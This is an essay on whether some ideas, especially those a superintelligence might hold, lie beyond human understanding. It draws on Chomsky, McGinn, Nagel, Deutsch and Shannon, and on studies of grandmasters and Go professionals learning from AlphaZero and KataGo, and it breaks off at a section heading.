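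Arguments that some ideas are closed to human minds usually start with animals. Nobody has taught a dog algebra, and the dog doesn't know that it is missing anything. The linguist Noam Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, gives the example of a rat in a maze where the correct turnings depend on prime numbers. A rat might memorise one short maze, but no training would enable it to work out that it should turn at the 23rd junction and go straight on at the 25th, because it has no concept of a prime. Chomsky cites no experiment, though few people would doubt the claim. In a conversation with another linguist, *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, he asks "are we some kind of angels?", since humans are animals too and he sees no reason why they should be the exception.

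The analogy shows that some minds are closed to some truths, but not that human minds are, because people might have passed a threshold that other animals have not. Several philosophers have argued that passing a threshold could not remove every limit.

### Limits built into the mind

In *The Modularity of Mind*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1983) discussed what he called epistemic boundedness, the idea that there are "endogenously determined constraints" on the problems people can solve and so on what they can know. "Endogenous" means that the constraints come from the mind's own make-up. Michael Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out Fodor's argument roughly as follows:

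1. Human minds have a built-in structure.
2. Any built-in structure limits what a mind can think.
3. A mind with such limits cannot think some important truths.
4. Human minds therefore cannot think some important truths.

Fodor defended the first premise by pointing out that things with no structure, such as bricks, don't learn anything. His argument applies to every mind, so a superintelligence would have limits too. Those limits might lie far beyond ours, or they might be different, in which case people could think some thoughts a superintelligence couldn't.

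Chomsky reaches a similar conclusion from biology. The genes that let people grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects that the genes that make some kinds of thought possible also rule out others. He separates problems, which people can solve in principle, from mysteries, which they cannot. Heredity was a problem in this sense even before biologists discovered the structure of DNA. What counts as a mystery depends on the species. Ants and bees, for example, navigate by instinct in ways that people can match only with instruments. Chomsky considers all this a "truism" for anyone who accepts modern biology.

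Vlerick accepts that the mind has limits but rejects the third premise. People might be unable to understand an alien's theory, but they could still have an accurate theory of their own about the same thing. Euclid, for example, had no algebra and could not have written (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², but he proved the same fact by cutting a square into two smaller squares and two equal rectangles.

This shows that closure doesn't follow from having limits, which is all Vlerick claims, but it doesn't guarantee that people will always find a second route. A shortage of concepts is also only one kind of limit. According to *Epistemic boundedness*, others come from how a mind combines concepts, how it arrives at hypotheses and how its machinery works. Someone might have every concept an idea requires and still be unable to combine them into that idea.

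### McGinn on consciousness

In *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), the philosopher Colin McGinn argued that people could never understand how the brain produces consciousness. He called a type of mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts "cannot extend to a grasp of" that property. Closure is relative if some other possible mind could grasp the property, and absolute if none could. Armadillos, for example, are only relatively closed to arithmetic, because humans can grasp it.

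McGinn assumed that some natural property of the brain explains how it produces conscious experience, and asked how people could discover it. He argued that introspection won't reveal it, because paying attention to a pain shows what the pain feels like but not how it depends on the brain. He thought studying the brain wouldn't reveal it either. People perceive objects arranged in space, and they explain what they observe with concepts of the same general kind. For instance, they arrived at the idea of a molecule by imagining something like a visible object but much smaller. McGinn thought no concept of that kind could explain how a brain produces experience.

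In a footnote, McGinn added that more intelligence would not help our descendants, however large their frontal lobes, if they still formed their concepts through perception and introspection. On this view, a superintelligence that was only a larger and faster version of a human mind could not solve the problem either. A mind that thought about brains the way people think about numbers, without relying on the senses, might find it easy.

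One weakness in McGinn's argument is its claim about where concepts come from. Physicists arrived at the concept of quantum states even though these are not much like small visible objects. McGinn also mentions that John Locke argued similarly in the seventeenth century that people would never understand the nature of solid matter, and that Locke now appears to have been wrong.

McGinn answers the common objection that anyone who can ask a question can probably find the answer. He imagines a mind that can form only ideas copied from its senses. Such a mind could never conceive of atoms, but it would still notice the things atoms explain and be permanently puzzled by them.

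### Truths that nobody could conceive

In *The View from Nowhere* (1986), Thomas Nagel defended the idea that there could be truths no human could conceive, against the objection that it makes no sense to talk about them. He considered people with a permanent mental age of nine, who cannot come to understand Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. If everyone alive were like this, one of them might suggest that there were truths none of them could ever grasp, and he would be right even though he could not give an example. Nagel thought that other beings might be related to us as we are to these people.

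Nagel's argument establishes only a possibility, and he gave no reason to think that such beings exist. But it means that people cannot dismiss the possibility just because they cannot name anything they are missing.

Nagel argued that people cannot know what it is like to be a bat. McGinn uses the same example and points out that complexity is not the obstacle. An experience as simple as seeing red can be unavailable to anyone who has never had it. If a superintelligence had experiences unlike any of ours, we probably could not know what they were like.

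This kind of closure may not exclude people from much science. Nicholas Saunderson, who lost his sight as a baby, lectured on optics at Cambridge in the early eighteenth century. He could explain how a prism separates red from blue without knowing what red looked like.

### Having a theory and picturing it

In *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, Vlerick and Boudry (2017) accuse McGinn of using "understanding" to mean both having an accurate theory of something and finding a theory intuitive. McGinn wants to show that people will never have the true theory of consciousness. Vlerick and Boudry say he offers evidence only that people are bewildered, and people could have the true theory and still find it baffling.

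The accusation fits McGinn's 1993 book *Problems in Philosophy*, from which his critics take most of their quotations, better than his 1989 paper. The paper argues that people could not form the necessary concept. But even there, McGinn relies on intuition at a crucial point, when he invites readers to try to imagine anything in the brain that would remove the mystery.

In *The end of science?*, Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020) illustrate the difference with the tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube. Nobody can picture one the way people picture a cube, but it is easy to work out how many edges it has. Sliding a square in a new direction makes a cube, and sliding a cube in a fourth direction makes a tesseract. The cube's 12 edges appear once at the start of the slide and once at the end, and each of its 8 corners traces out one more edge, so the tesseract has 12 + 12 + 8 = 32 edges.

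Someone who follows this knows why the answer is 32 and can adapt the method to five dimensions, where the answer is 80. So she understands the result in every way that matters for using it, even though she can't picture it. A theory that made correct predictions for reasons nobody could explain would be a much more serious case. Boudry and colleagues call any failure to grasp a theory intuitively "imaginative closure", so their distinction doesn't separate the person who cannot picture a tesseract from the person who has no idea why a theory works.

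Their main example is quantum mechanics. Richard Feynman said that "nobody understands quantum mechanics", but physicists use it to make extremely accurate predictions. Beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate even trivial results, but experts often know what sort of answer to expect and can sense that a conclusion is wrong before they find the mistake.

Experts come to understand strange ideas partly by connecting them to familiar ones. Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, for instance, a particle cannot have both an exact position and an exact momentum. Any wave has a similar limitation. A very short burst of sound has no exact pitch, because it has too few vibrations to define one. In quantum mechanics, a particle's momentum depends on its wavelength, so the uncertainty principle follows from this limitation of waves.

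Analogies can also build on one another. Isaac Newton explained orbits by imagining a cannonball fired from a very high mountain, and Ernest Rutherford later compared the atom to the solar system. Each comparison relied on something that had itself once needed explaining. Physics teachers eventually drop the planetary atom because it is wrong in important ways, but by then it has helped students reach a better theory.

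Chomsky draws a more pessimistic lesson from physics. Newton's law of gravity implied that bodies pull on each other across empty space, which Newton called "so great an Absurdity" that no competent thinker could believe it. He never found an explanation that satisfied him. Chomsky says that scientists responded by lowering their standards from understanding the world itself to understanding theories about it.

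Einstein's general relativity later removed the instantaneous pull across space in Newton's theory of gravity. In Einstein's theory, matter bends space and time nearby, and the effects spread outwards at the speed of light. This didn't bring back the world of pushes and pulls that Newton's contemporaries wanted, but physicists can now say a lot about why gravity works as it does, and they no longer find it absurd. That may be because they understand more, or because they have stopped asking for the kind of explanation Newton wanted.

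### Tools and other people

Boudry and colleagues also object that pessimists consider only what one brain can do alone. People use instruments to detect ultraviolet light, which they cannot see, and computers to model the climate, which no scientist could work out in her head. Probably nobody understands every detail of how physicists discovered the Higgs boson, but together the physicists do.

In one thought experiment, aliens visit the Earth 40,000 years ago to report on human prospects. They might note that our ancestors' brains evolved to deal with medium-sized objects moving at low speeds, and conclude that humans would never understand curved space or quantum mechanics. They would be wrong, even though human brains have changed little since then.

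The example is slightly biased against the aliens, because it mentions only subjects they would have been wrong about. If they would have been right about others, we may not know that those subjects exist.

If there is a limit, Boudry and colleagues expect progress to get slower and slower without ever reaching a point where people have to stop. They admit that some theories may eventually be too hard for anyone to grasp. They think the burden of proof is on pessimists to show that no combination of tools, including ones nobody has invented yet, could help with a given mystery. It is fair to ask this of McGinn, who claims to know that one problem is insoluble for us. But placing the burden of proof on pessimists does not support the opposite claim, that people can understand everything.

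It is also unclear what counts as a tool. If a superintelligence counts, then the claim that humans with their tools can understand whatever a superintelligence can is trivially true. A person who uses a telescope or a notebook still does the understanding, which would not be the case if a machine did all the reasoning and reported its conclusion. A community of specialists can have a milder version of this problem, since they may understand every part of a theory between them without any one of them seeing how the parts fit together.

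### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, calls humans universal explainers, meaning that they can understand anything that can be explained. He gave the argument in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity* and again in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*. It goes roughly like this:

1. The brain is a universal computer, so with enough time and memory it can run any program that any other computer can run.
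2. The hardware of two minds can therefore differ only in speed and memory, because either could imitate any special-purpose part that the other had.
3. Tools can supply more speed and memory, whether they are pencils or computers connected to the brain.
4. People can create explanations of every kind, so no explanation is beyond them because of the sort of explanation it is.
5. People can therefore understand anything that any other mind can understand.

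**The brain as a universal computer.** Strictly speaking, a universal computer needs unlimited memory, which no brain or laptop has. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion of the book, includes this objection and an obvious reply that seems good enough: people can make more memory whenever they need it.

A more serious problem comes from a guess Deutsch shared with Patel, that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone rearranged its neurons in the right way. If so, apes have nearly everything the first three steps require and still cannot learn quantum mechanics, so the ability to understand must come from the mind's program, not its hardware. An ape that needed its neurons rearranged to learn algebra would be closed to algebra in any ordinary sense, and people would be closed to a superintelligence's ideas in the same sense if they needed equally drastic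 changes to grasp them.

**Speed and memory from tools.** A notebook extends long-term memory, but its owner can still think about only a few items at a time. To enlarge working memory, engineers would have to connect computers to the brain much more closely than anyone has so far. Deutsch argues that any technology that lets a machine think faster could also speed up human thought. *The Fallacy of Universal Intelligence* replies that such a radical change would create a different kind of intelligence.

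One participant in the online discussion agreed that he could come to understand anything if someone slowly added hardware to his brain, but he doubted that his future self could explain it all to his present self. He compared this to explaining to his kindergarten self how group theory, a branch of algebra, applies to semiconductors. The child could learn to follow some of the rules but would have no idea what they were for. Even if Deutsch is right about augmented people, it remains an open question what people without the added hardware could understand.

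A human could work through a superintelligence's program by hand without understanding the superintelligence, though many people take the argument to be that doing so would bring understanding. John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980, shows why it wouldn't be enough. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and answers written questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. His answers are perfect, but he doesn't understand a word of them. Some philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. Even if they do, the man still doesn't, and a human working through the superintelligence's program would be in his position.

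He would also need a very long time. A language model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token does about 200 billion arithmetic operations per token. A person who did one operation per second without sleeping would take about 6,300 years to produce one token and over six billion years to produce a million. Yudkowsky's "billions of years of labor" was therefore a reasonable guess for a long piece of reasoning.

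Deutsch himself avoids this mistake. In passages quoted in the online discussion, he distinguishes universal computers from universal explainers. He says that today's computers are already universal computers, but that a machine able to explain things would need a further "jump to universality". Universal computation therefore cannot prove the fourth step, and Deutsch needs a separate argument for it.

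David Deutsch argues that positing a realm explicable only to superhumans is "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural", because anyone could defend any myth the same way. Colin McGinn's example of monkeys and electrons suggests otherwise, since electrons are beyond a monkey's understanding but are not supernatural.

Deutsch would answer that humans explain things and monkeys do not. He told Patel that a cat that learns to open a door is running a sophisticated inherited program, while people telling stories around a campfire are doing something simpler in one way, but creative. He thinks that only creative beings can form explanations. The disagreement is over whether this ability comes in degrees, in which case the animal analogy still applies, or all at once, in which case humans have all of it and a superintelligence could have no more.

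Chomsky replies to Deutsch that human explanations may go on forever and still leave some ideas out of reach, because "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". English has infinitely many sentences but does not include Greek ones, just as the whole numbers never end but leave out most of the real numbers.

The logic is right, but the examples give Chomsky little support. English contains no Greek sentences, yet an English speaker can express more or less any thought that a Greek speaker can. Similarly, there are enough whole numbers to give a separate code number to every real number that anyone could define in a finite language. An infinite system can lack many expressions and still represent whatever they represent. It could also be unable to represent some things, and neither argument establishes which is true of human thought.

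Deutsch told Patel that no experiment could refute his view, because it is a philosophical theory. When someone claims that something is impossible, he asks for an explanation. Logicians have provided such explanations by proving that some mathematical statements are undecidable. He argues that even undecidability would not make physics incomprehensible. If a law of nature contained a function that nobody could compute, physicists could still name the function and study its properties. Asking for an explanation is a sensible way to judge claims about particular mysteries, but people who lacked the concepts for some truth would have trouble explaining why they couldn't understand it.

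Patel objected that the argument seems to prove too much. He cited a survey in which more than a fifth of American adults scored at the lowest level of literacy, where people have trouble adding up the figures on a bank deposit slip, and asked whether all of them could learn quantum computing.

Deutsch said that anyone could understand any idea that humans can understand, and that no idea is closed to human minds, apart from those of people with serious brain defects. He compared people who don't understand an idea with a friend who would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to another country and quickly learned a language they had never expected to need.

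Patel then cited identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores have a correlation of about 0.8, as evidence that hardware matters. Deutsch suggested that parents might treat children differently because of some unidentified trait, which is a weak explanation unless someone can say what the trait is. But twin studies don't refute Deutsch, because they compare how well people do on a test at a given time, not what they could learn with unlimited time and excellent teaching.

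They do suggest that his "can" includes many people who never will. Someone who would need decades of work to learn quantum computing, and has no reason to do that work, can understand it in his sense but never will.

Deutsch accepts that time imposes limits. Some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of cities, would take a person longer than the age of the universe to solve. He also accepts that the universe might contain only enough matter and energy for a finite amount of thought, though he guesses that there is no such limit. He says that this limit would come from cosmology rather than the human mind, and that people could still choose which ideas to pursue.

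His claim is therefore only about what is possible in principle. In practice, much depends on whether people can break a superintelligence's ideas into a reasonable number of pieces.

### Cutting an idea into small pieces

Suppose a superintelligence has a rule for deciding whether a patient should take a certain drug. The rule depends on 40 yes-or-no facts, such as whether the patient smokes. No one can think about 40 interacting facts at once, but anyone can break the rule into smaller rules.

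She starts by making one rule for smokers and another for non-smokers, each of which depends on only 39 facts. The combined rule gives yes if the patient smokes *and* the smokers' rule gives yes, *or* if the patient does not smoke *and* the non-smokers' rule gives yes. She splits each of the two rules in the same way, using the next fact, and continues until no facts are left. Every step then combines at most two yes-or-no answers into one, which anyone can do.

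This works for any yes-or-no rule, however strange. Chomsky's rat, by contrast, cannot write a rule down or follow one written by someone else. This also weakens a conjecture from McGinn's 1993 book. As Vlerick explains, McGinn thought that people can understand only what they can build from basic elements that combine according to laws, and that consciousness is not like that. Whether or not he was right about consciousness, this restriction would not rule out any yes-or-no rule, because people can build all such rules from basic elements.

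The problem is that each split doubles the number of rules, so 40 splits produce about a trillion. In 1949 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, proved that most rules have no alternative that takes only a few steps. He was studying circuits of electrical switches, but the same reasoning shows that most rules with *n* inputs need about 2^n/n steps when each step has two inputs.

The proof works by counting the possible rules. Twenty yes-or-no facts can be combined in 1,048,576 ways, and a rule can answer yes or no for each combination. That makes 2^1,048,576 different rules, a number with 315,653 digits.

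Each step of a 1,000-step procedure applies one of the 16 possible operations on two yes-or-no inputs. Each input is one of the 20 original facts or the result of an earlier step, so there are at most 1,019 to choose from. This gives fewer than 17 million options for each step and fewer than 10^7,221 procedures altogether. That is negligible compared with the number of rules, so almost no rule has a procedure this short. Procedures need about 52,000 steps before there are enough of them to cover every rule.

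| Yes-or-no facts | Steps that most rules need | Time to read them at one per second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 52,000 | 15 hours |
| 30 | 36 million | 14 months |
| 40 | 27 billion | 870 years |
| 60 | 19 million billion | 600 million years |

Clever definitions would do little to change this, because any language has far fewer short descriptions than there are rules to describe. Most rules with 40 inputs need about 2^40 bits, or 137 gigabytes, in any language.

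A superintelligence would also need 137 gigabytes to store the rule, but even a laptop can hold that much. It could then use the rule as a basic step in its reasoning, while a person would never finish learning it. Even so, the superintelligence might have nothing to explain. If the shortest description of a rule is a list of its answers, there is no further reason why one patient gets a yes and another a no. Deutsch's claim covers only what can be explained, so a rule like this would not be a counterexample.

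Some rules are far simpler. To find out whether the number of yeses among 40 facts is odd, someone can check whether the first two answers differ, compare the result with the third answer, and so on through the list. This takes 39 steps instead of 27 billion. She can also say in one sentence what the steps do, and the same sentence would work for 60 facts or 600.

Whether the steps can be summarized matters as much as how many there are. When a rule has structure, people can usually describe what a group of steps achieves, such as counting the yeses, and then forget the details. In a typical rule, no description of what a group of 1,000 steps does is shorter than the list of steps itself. Someone who read all 52,000 steps of a typical rule with 20 inputs would understand each step but, like the man in Searle's room, would not understand the whole.

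Shannon's argument applies only to ideas that someone can express as rules with definite inputs, and it doesn't cover what it is like to be a bat.

### Whether useful ideas have structure

Most of what a superintelligence would find useful probably has structure, because the superintelligence has to discover it somehow. If a rule with 40 inputs has no structure, knowing the right answer for half a trillion combinations doesn't help a mind predict the answers for the other half trillion. It could learn such a rule only by checking every case or being told every answer. Any rule that a superintelligence works out from a limited number of examples must therefore have patterns that carry over from one case to another.

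Evolution provides some evidence too. Boudry and colleagues mention the argument that large brains would not have been worth the energy they use if they could not make sense of the world. This is a reason to expect patterns in the environments where our ancestors lived, but not necessarily in the behaviour of subatomic particles or financial markets.

Structure comes in degrees, and a rule with enough structure that a machine might find it may still be too long for a person to learn. For example, a rule with 40 inputs that takes a million steps is 27,000 times shorter than a typical rule with that many inputs. A tiny fraction of the trillion possible cases would contain enough information to identify it almost exactly. A chess master takes about ten years to learn some 50,000 patterns. At that rate, a person would need 200 years to learn a million steps, if a step is roughly as hard to learn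 as a pattern, which is only a guess.

If useful ideas of this size exist, they are the ones most likely to be beyond human understanding. They are regular enough for a machine to discover and have too many separate parts for a person to learn. Unlike a list of arbitrary answers, they could have real explanations that are very long. Deutsch could correctly say that the only obstacle is speed and memory, but people with ordinary amounts of both would still be unable to learn these ideas.

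Biology probably contains ideas like this. In 2020 Google DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins from the sequence of their building blocks, using roughly 90 million learned numbers. Biologists understand the forces that fold a protein, and engineers know how they trained the program, but nobody has a short rule that leads from sequence to shape. One might still exist, since neural networks often use many more numbers than they need. But evolution selected proteins because they worked, regardless of whether they were easy to explain.

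The prospects for human understanding look better in mathematics and basic physics. Newton's law of gravity fits on one line, and the typical definition in Mathlib stays short at every level, although people may have chosen the parts of mathematics where that is possible. People can also learn a great many arbitrary facts if they start early enough. Every language has tens of thousands of words whose sounds are mostly unrelated to their meanings, and children learn thousands of them without apparent effort.

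When an idea is too large to learn in full, people may be able to learn a simpler version. A doctor could remember the five facts that usually decide whether a patient should take a drug and leave the exceptions to the machine. How well this works depends on the rule's structure. If the rule is to give the drug when an odd number of 40 facts are true, a doctor who ignores one fact will be right only half the time, even though the full rule fits in one sentence. A million-step rule might lose little accuracy when cut to a hundred steps, but she would have to compare her answers with the machine's to find out.

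## What people have learned from superhuman chess and Go programs

Chess and Go are a practical test of how much people can learn from a system that outperforms them. Programs have beaten the best human players for years, professionals train with the programs every day, and both games have a clear measure of success.

Google DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games, so if it shares a concept with human players, it did not copy that concept from them. Its neural network suggests moves for a position and estimates who is likely to win. A search then plays out possible continuations and uses the network to judge them.

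### Human concepts in AlphaZero's network

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked in the network for familiar chess concepts, ranging from whether a player still has both bishops to how safe the king is. They tried to predict each concept's value by multiplying each neuron's activity by a fixed weight and adding up the results. They fitted the weights on up to 100,000 positions from human games, then tested them on other positions.

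This worked for many of the concepts, though not perfectly, and much less well on an untrained network. In a separate test, they tried to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win from the number of pieces on each side. The weight for each piece settled close to the standard value that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen.

The match with human concepts was only partial. As AlphaZero improved, its later layers became less useful for predicting how Stockfish, a conventional chess program, counts material. The same eventually happened with Stockfish's measure of threats. Most of the patterns McGrath and colleagues found in the later layers remain unexplained. AlphaZero may have moved beyond human concepts, or it may still use them in a form that a weighted sum can't detect.

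Some of AlphaZero's differences from human players may not reflect better knowledge. McGrath's group trained AlphaZero four times and compared the resulting networks on the Ruy Lopez, a common opening in which many experts think two of Black's replies are equally good. Two of the networks gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave the second reply a probability almost as high.

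### Finding concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not have, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), gives each player's results.

They represented a concept as a direction in the network's activity, which is again a list of weights, one for each neuron in a layer. But this time nobody told the computer what concept to look for. Schut's group took a line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen and a worse line that it had rejected. They then looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher score at every move:

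*v · z⁺(t) > v · z⁻(t)* for each move *t*

In this formula, *v* is the list of weights, and *z⁺(t)* and *z⁻(t)* are the network's activity after *t* moves of the chosen and rejected lines. If AlphaZero chose a line because the line made its pieces more active, the weights should reflect that. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Many lists of weights can satisfy the inequality, so the method picks the one with the smallest total, which gives most neurons a weight of zero.

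The method produces many directions, most of them uninteresting. To favour advanced ideas, Schut's group used positions where two versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They then applied two filters.

The researchers also tested whether another network could learn each direction. They collected other positions where the direction separated good lines of play from bad ones. They then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished one in less than 20% of these positions, trained it on some of them and tested it on the rest. The same version improved much less when trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. In the examples they report, 50 passes through a small set of positions improved the earlier version as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training. This test eliminated 97.6% of the directions.

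To test whether the remaining directions were new to people, the researchers tried to rebuild each one twice from patterns in the network's activity, once using AlphaZero's games and once using grandmasters' games. They kept a direction only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always gave the closer fit. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of the original directions.

The second filter measures what people play, which may differ from what they know. A grandmaster might know an idea but avoid it because it is too risky in a timed game.

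The first filter matters more for whether people can keep up. Schut and colleagues expected many of the raw directions to be familiar ideas or quirks of a single position. But a direction could also fail the filter because it was a real concept that the earlier network couldn't learn from a few examples. The grandmasters never saw the rejected directions. If AlphaZero has knowledge that people can't learn, this filter probably removed it, so the study doesn't show what share of AlphaZero's knowledge people can learn.

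### Teaching four grandmasters

The four players had all held world championship titles of some kind. Each first tried to solve puzzles based on three or four of the surviving concepts, with four puzzles per concept. They then studied the same puzzles alongside AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody named or described the concepts to them. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

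| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterwards, on new puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The final puzzles were new, so the players could not have improved by memorising answers. But the study had no control group of players who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had used that control for the networks. The grandmasters may have learned only to look for strange moves. Schut's group acknowledge this possibility, but think players this experienced already look for such moves. The final puzzles may also have been easier by chance.

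The statistics are also weaker than they look. The paper reports an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But if scores rose on some concepts, stayed the same on some and fell on others, as the paper says, the standard error across 13 concepts must be at least about 0.3, so the gain is less than three standard errors from zero. That is still some evidence of learning, but any one player's result could easily be luck.

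One of the puzzles illustrates what the players were learning. The grandmaster moved a bishop to a sensible square near the centre. AlphaZero first moved the bishop further forward, inviting Black to attack it with a pawn, and then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour draws the pawn forward and leaves a weakness near Black's king, though it seems to waste a move. Several moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and simply continues developing the other pieces. White stands better after this sacrifice because Black's pawn has moved, and would lose if the pawn were still on its old square.

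Chess players have no word for this plan as a whole, though they have words for each of its parts, such as provoking a weakness or sacrificing a piece for long-term gain. Schut's group found it hard to label any of the concepts without oversimplifying them, and said that what two puzzles on the same concept have in common may not be obvious. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before studying it and two of four afterward. The grandmaster called one idea in it "not natural" but could explain what the moves were for.

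In Yudkowsky's terms, this looks like a structure that a person can build from familiar primitives and that AlphaZero may use as a single unit. That supports Damien Sullivan's view that people could understand ideas they would never have invented, at least for concepts that had already passed a test of whether they could be taught.

### Professional Go after AlphaGo

Evidence from Go covers far more players. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, and programs of similar strength became available to professionals over the next year or so. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made in the first 60 moves of games played between 1950 and 2021.

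The researchers judged each move with KataGo, a superhuman Go program. If KataGo's own choice would have given the player a 55% chance of winning and the player's move gave 52%, the move scored 97 out of 100. Average scores barely rose in the 66 years before AlphaGo's victory, then rose sharply.

After 2016, players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game. Shin's group called a move novel if it produced a sequence that no earlier game in their data contained. Before AlphaGo, novel moves scored about 0.61 points below other moves. Afterwards, novel moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, so the difference almost disappeared.

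Each player makes 30 of the first 60 moves, so if the gains simply added up, a gain of 0.6 percentage points per move would be worth 18 percentage points by move 60 against an opponent who had not improved.

The improvement is easy to exaggerate. The essayist Henrik Karlsson later corrected his claim that within a few years the weakest professionals were better than the strongest had been before AI. He had mistaken the uncertainty around the average for the spread between players.

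### Copying or understanding

Players might have improved by memorising the programs' moves. For generations, Go teachers warned against invading a corner very early in the game, because it gives the opponent a strong wall of stones facing the centre. AI programs often do it anyway, and professionals now do too. A player can copy the move without knowing why it works, but one who has learned that the wall is worth less than people thought can apply this in other positions.

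Shin and colleagues tested the memorisation theory in several ways. About 40% of the moves in their data matched KataGo's first choice, and the other 60% also improved after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 improved too, although 99% of games have left all known sequences by move 21. Players responded better when an opponent departed from the program's recommended line. Shin's group also added 600,000 moves from games between AI programs to the data, treating those games as if they had come first. The rise in novelty hardly changed, so players were not just repeating sequences that the programs had already played.

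These tests rule out the simplest kind of copying, but Go players also memorise sequences for single corners, and a position that is new as a whole can still contain four familiar corners. A player who has memorised thousands of corner sequences from KataGo might therefore do better at move 30 of a new game without knowing why any of them works. Most players have probably improved through both memorisation and understanding.

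Reports from 2026 emphasize copying more. Griffin (2026), in *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike*, says that AI has overturned centuries-old principles about the best moves. According to Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think*, professionals now practise reproducing AI moves instead of developing their own style, and Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked player, matches the AI's choice over 37% of the time. That figure is poor evidence of copying, because professionals matched KataGo about 40% of the time in data from 1950 to 2021, most of which predates superhuman programs. The two figures may cover different parts of the game, though.

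Players' accounts of their own understanding are more informative. In February 2026 Michelle Kim reported in *MIT Technology Review* that even the best professionals do not understand all of the programs' moves. One of them said of the AI, "It seems like it's thinking in a higher dimension", in a passage that towforce (2026) quoted on a computer-chess forum. Lee Sedol, who has retired, compared today's training to copying from an answer key.

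### Attempts outside chess and Go

Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues studied this kind of learning in a controlled experiment with 1,155 people (*Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, 2025). Participants made ten moves through a network of points, gaining or losing rewards with each move. The best strategy was to accept losses early, because these led to much larger rewards later. A learning program found it in under five minutes by practising on 1,000 networks. Of 600 people in groups without machines, only one discovered it.

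In another 15 groups, the first generation included three machine players. Each later generation could watch players from the one before and see who had scored well. People in nine of the groups were still using the machines' strategy in the last generation, long after the machines had gone, while people in the other six learned it but then lost it.

Brinkmann and colleagues designed the task so that the strategy was hard to discover but easy to grasp once seen. Even so, only about 30% to 50% of people in each later generation mentioned it when they described how they had played. The researchers contrast the strategy with AlphaFold's predictions, which have not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold.

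When a strategy is harder to pick up by watching, people need someone to explain it. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025) tested whether language models could write the explanations. The strategy was to choose the most informative example to look at next. Participants practised on electrical circuits, then tried to apply it in two other subjects with a similar structure. Some worked alone, some read explanations by a language model, and some read short explanations by human experts. The models' explanations were not good enough to teach the strategy. Models have improved a lot since then, so this may no longer be true.

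Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that people and machines need new words for each other's concepts. Calling something in a network "sentiment" because it resembles sentiment encourages researchers to assume that it matches the human concept. A new word reminds them that it may not. One objection is that people can always describe a new concept in existing words. Hewitt's group reply that a long description is hard to combine with other ideas, just as it would be hard to talk about houses if people had to explain what a house is every time they mentioned one.

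They also showed how to add a made-up word to a language model. A model turns each word into a list of numbers before processing it. They adjusted the new word's numbers, and nothing else in the model, until using the word in a request produced the kind of answer they wanted.

In one trial, the word stood for whatever the model considered a good answer. The model rated responses 3.8 out of 5 on average when the request was for extremely good answers in this sense, and 3.2 when it was for extremely *not* good ones. The "good" answers tended to be effusive, and the "not good" ones were often refusals. People can learn something about the model's standards from this, but not much more than they could have learned by reading its ratings.

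In a follow-up, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) asked models to explain such words. They trained words for seven concepts, such as flattery and wrong answers, and measured how far each word moved the model from its normal behaviour towards the training examples. The words covered 92% of the distance on average. When the researchers replaced each word with the model's own English description of it, the descriptions covered 83%.

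One explanation made no sense to people, but they could still use it to get shorter answers. The model gave "lack" as a synonym for a word that produced one-sentence answers. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", the average response fell from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. This also worked on a different, larger model, whose median response fell from 37 sentences to four.

People already had all seven concepts, so it is unsurprising that English could describe most of them. Nobody has yet used this method to teach people a concept they lacked. Schut's group avoided having to describe concepts in words by teaching with examples alone, but that may work only for students as good as world champions.

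### Why people still lose

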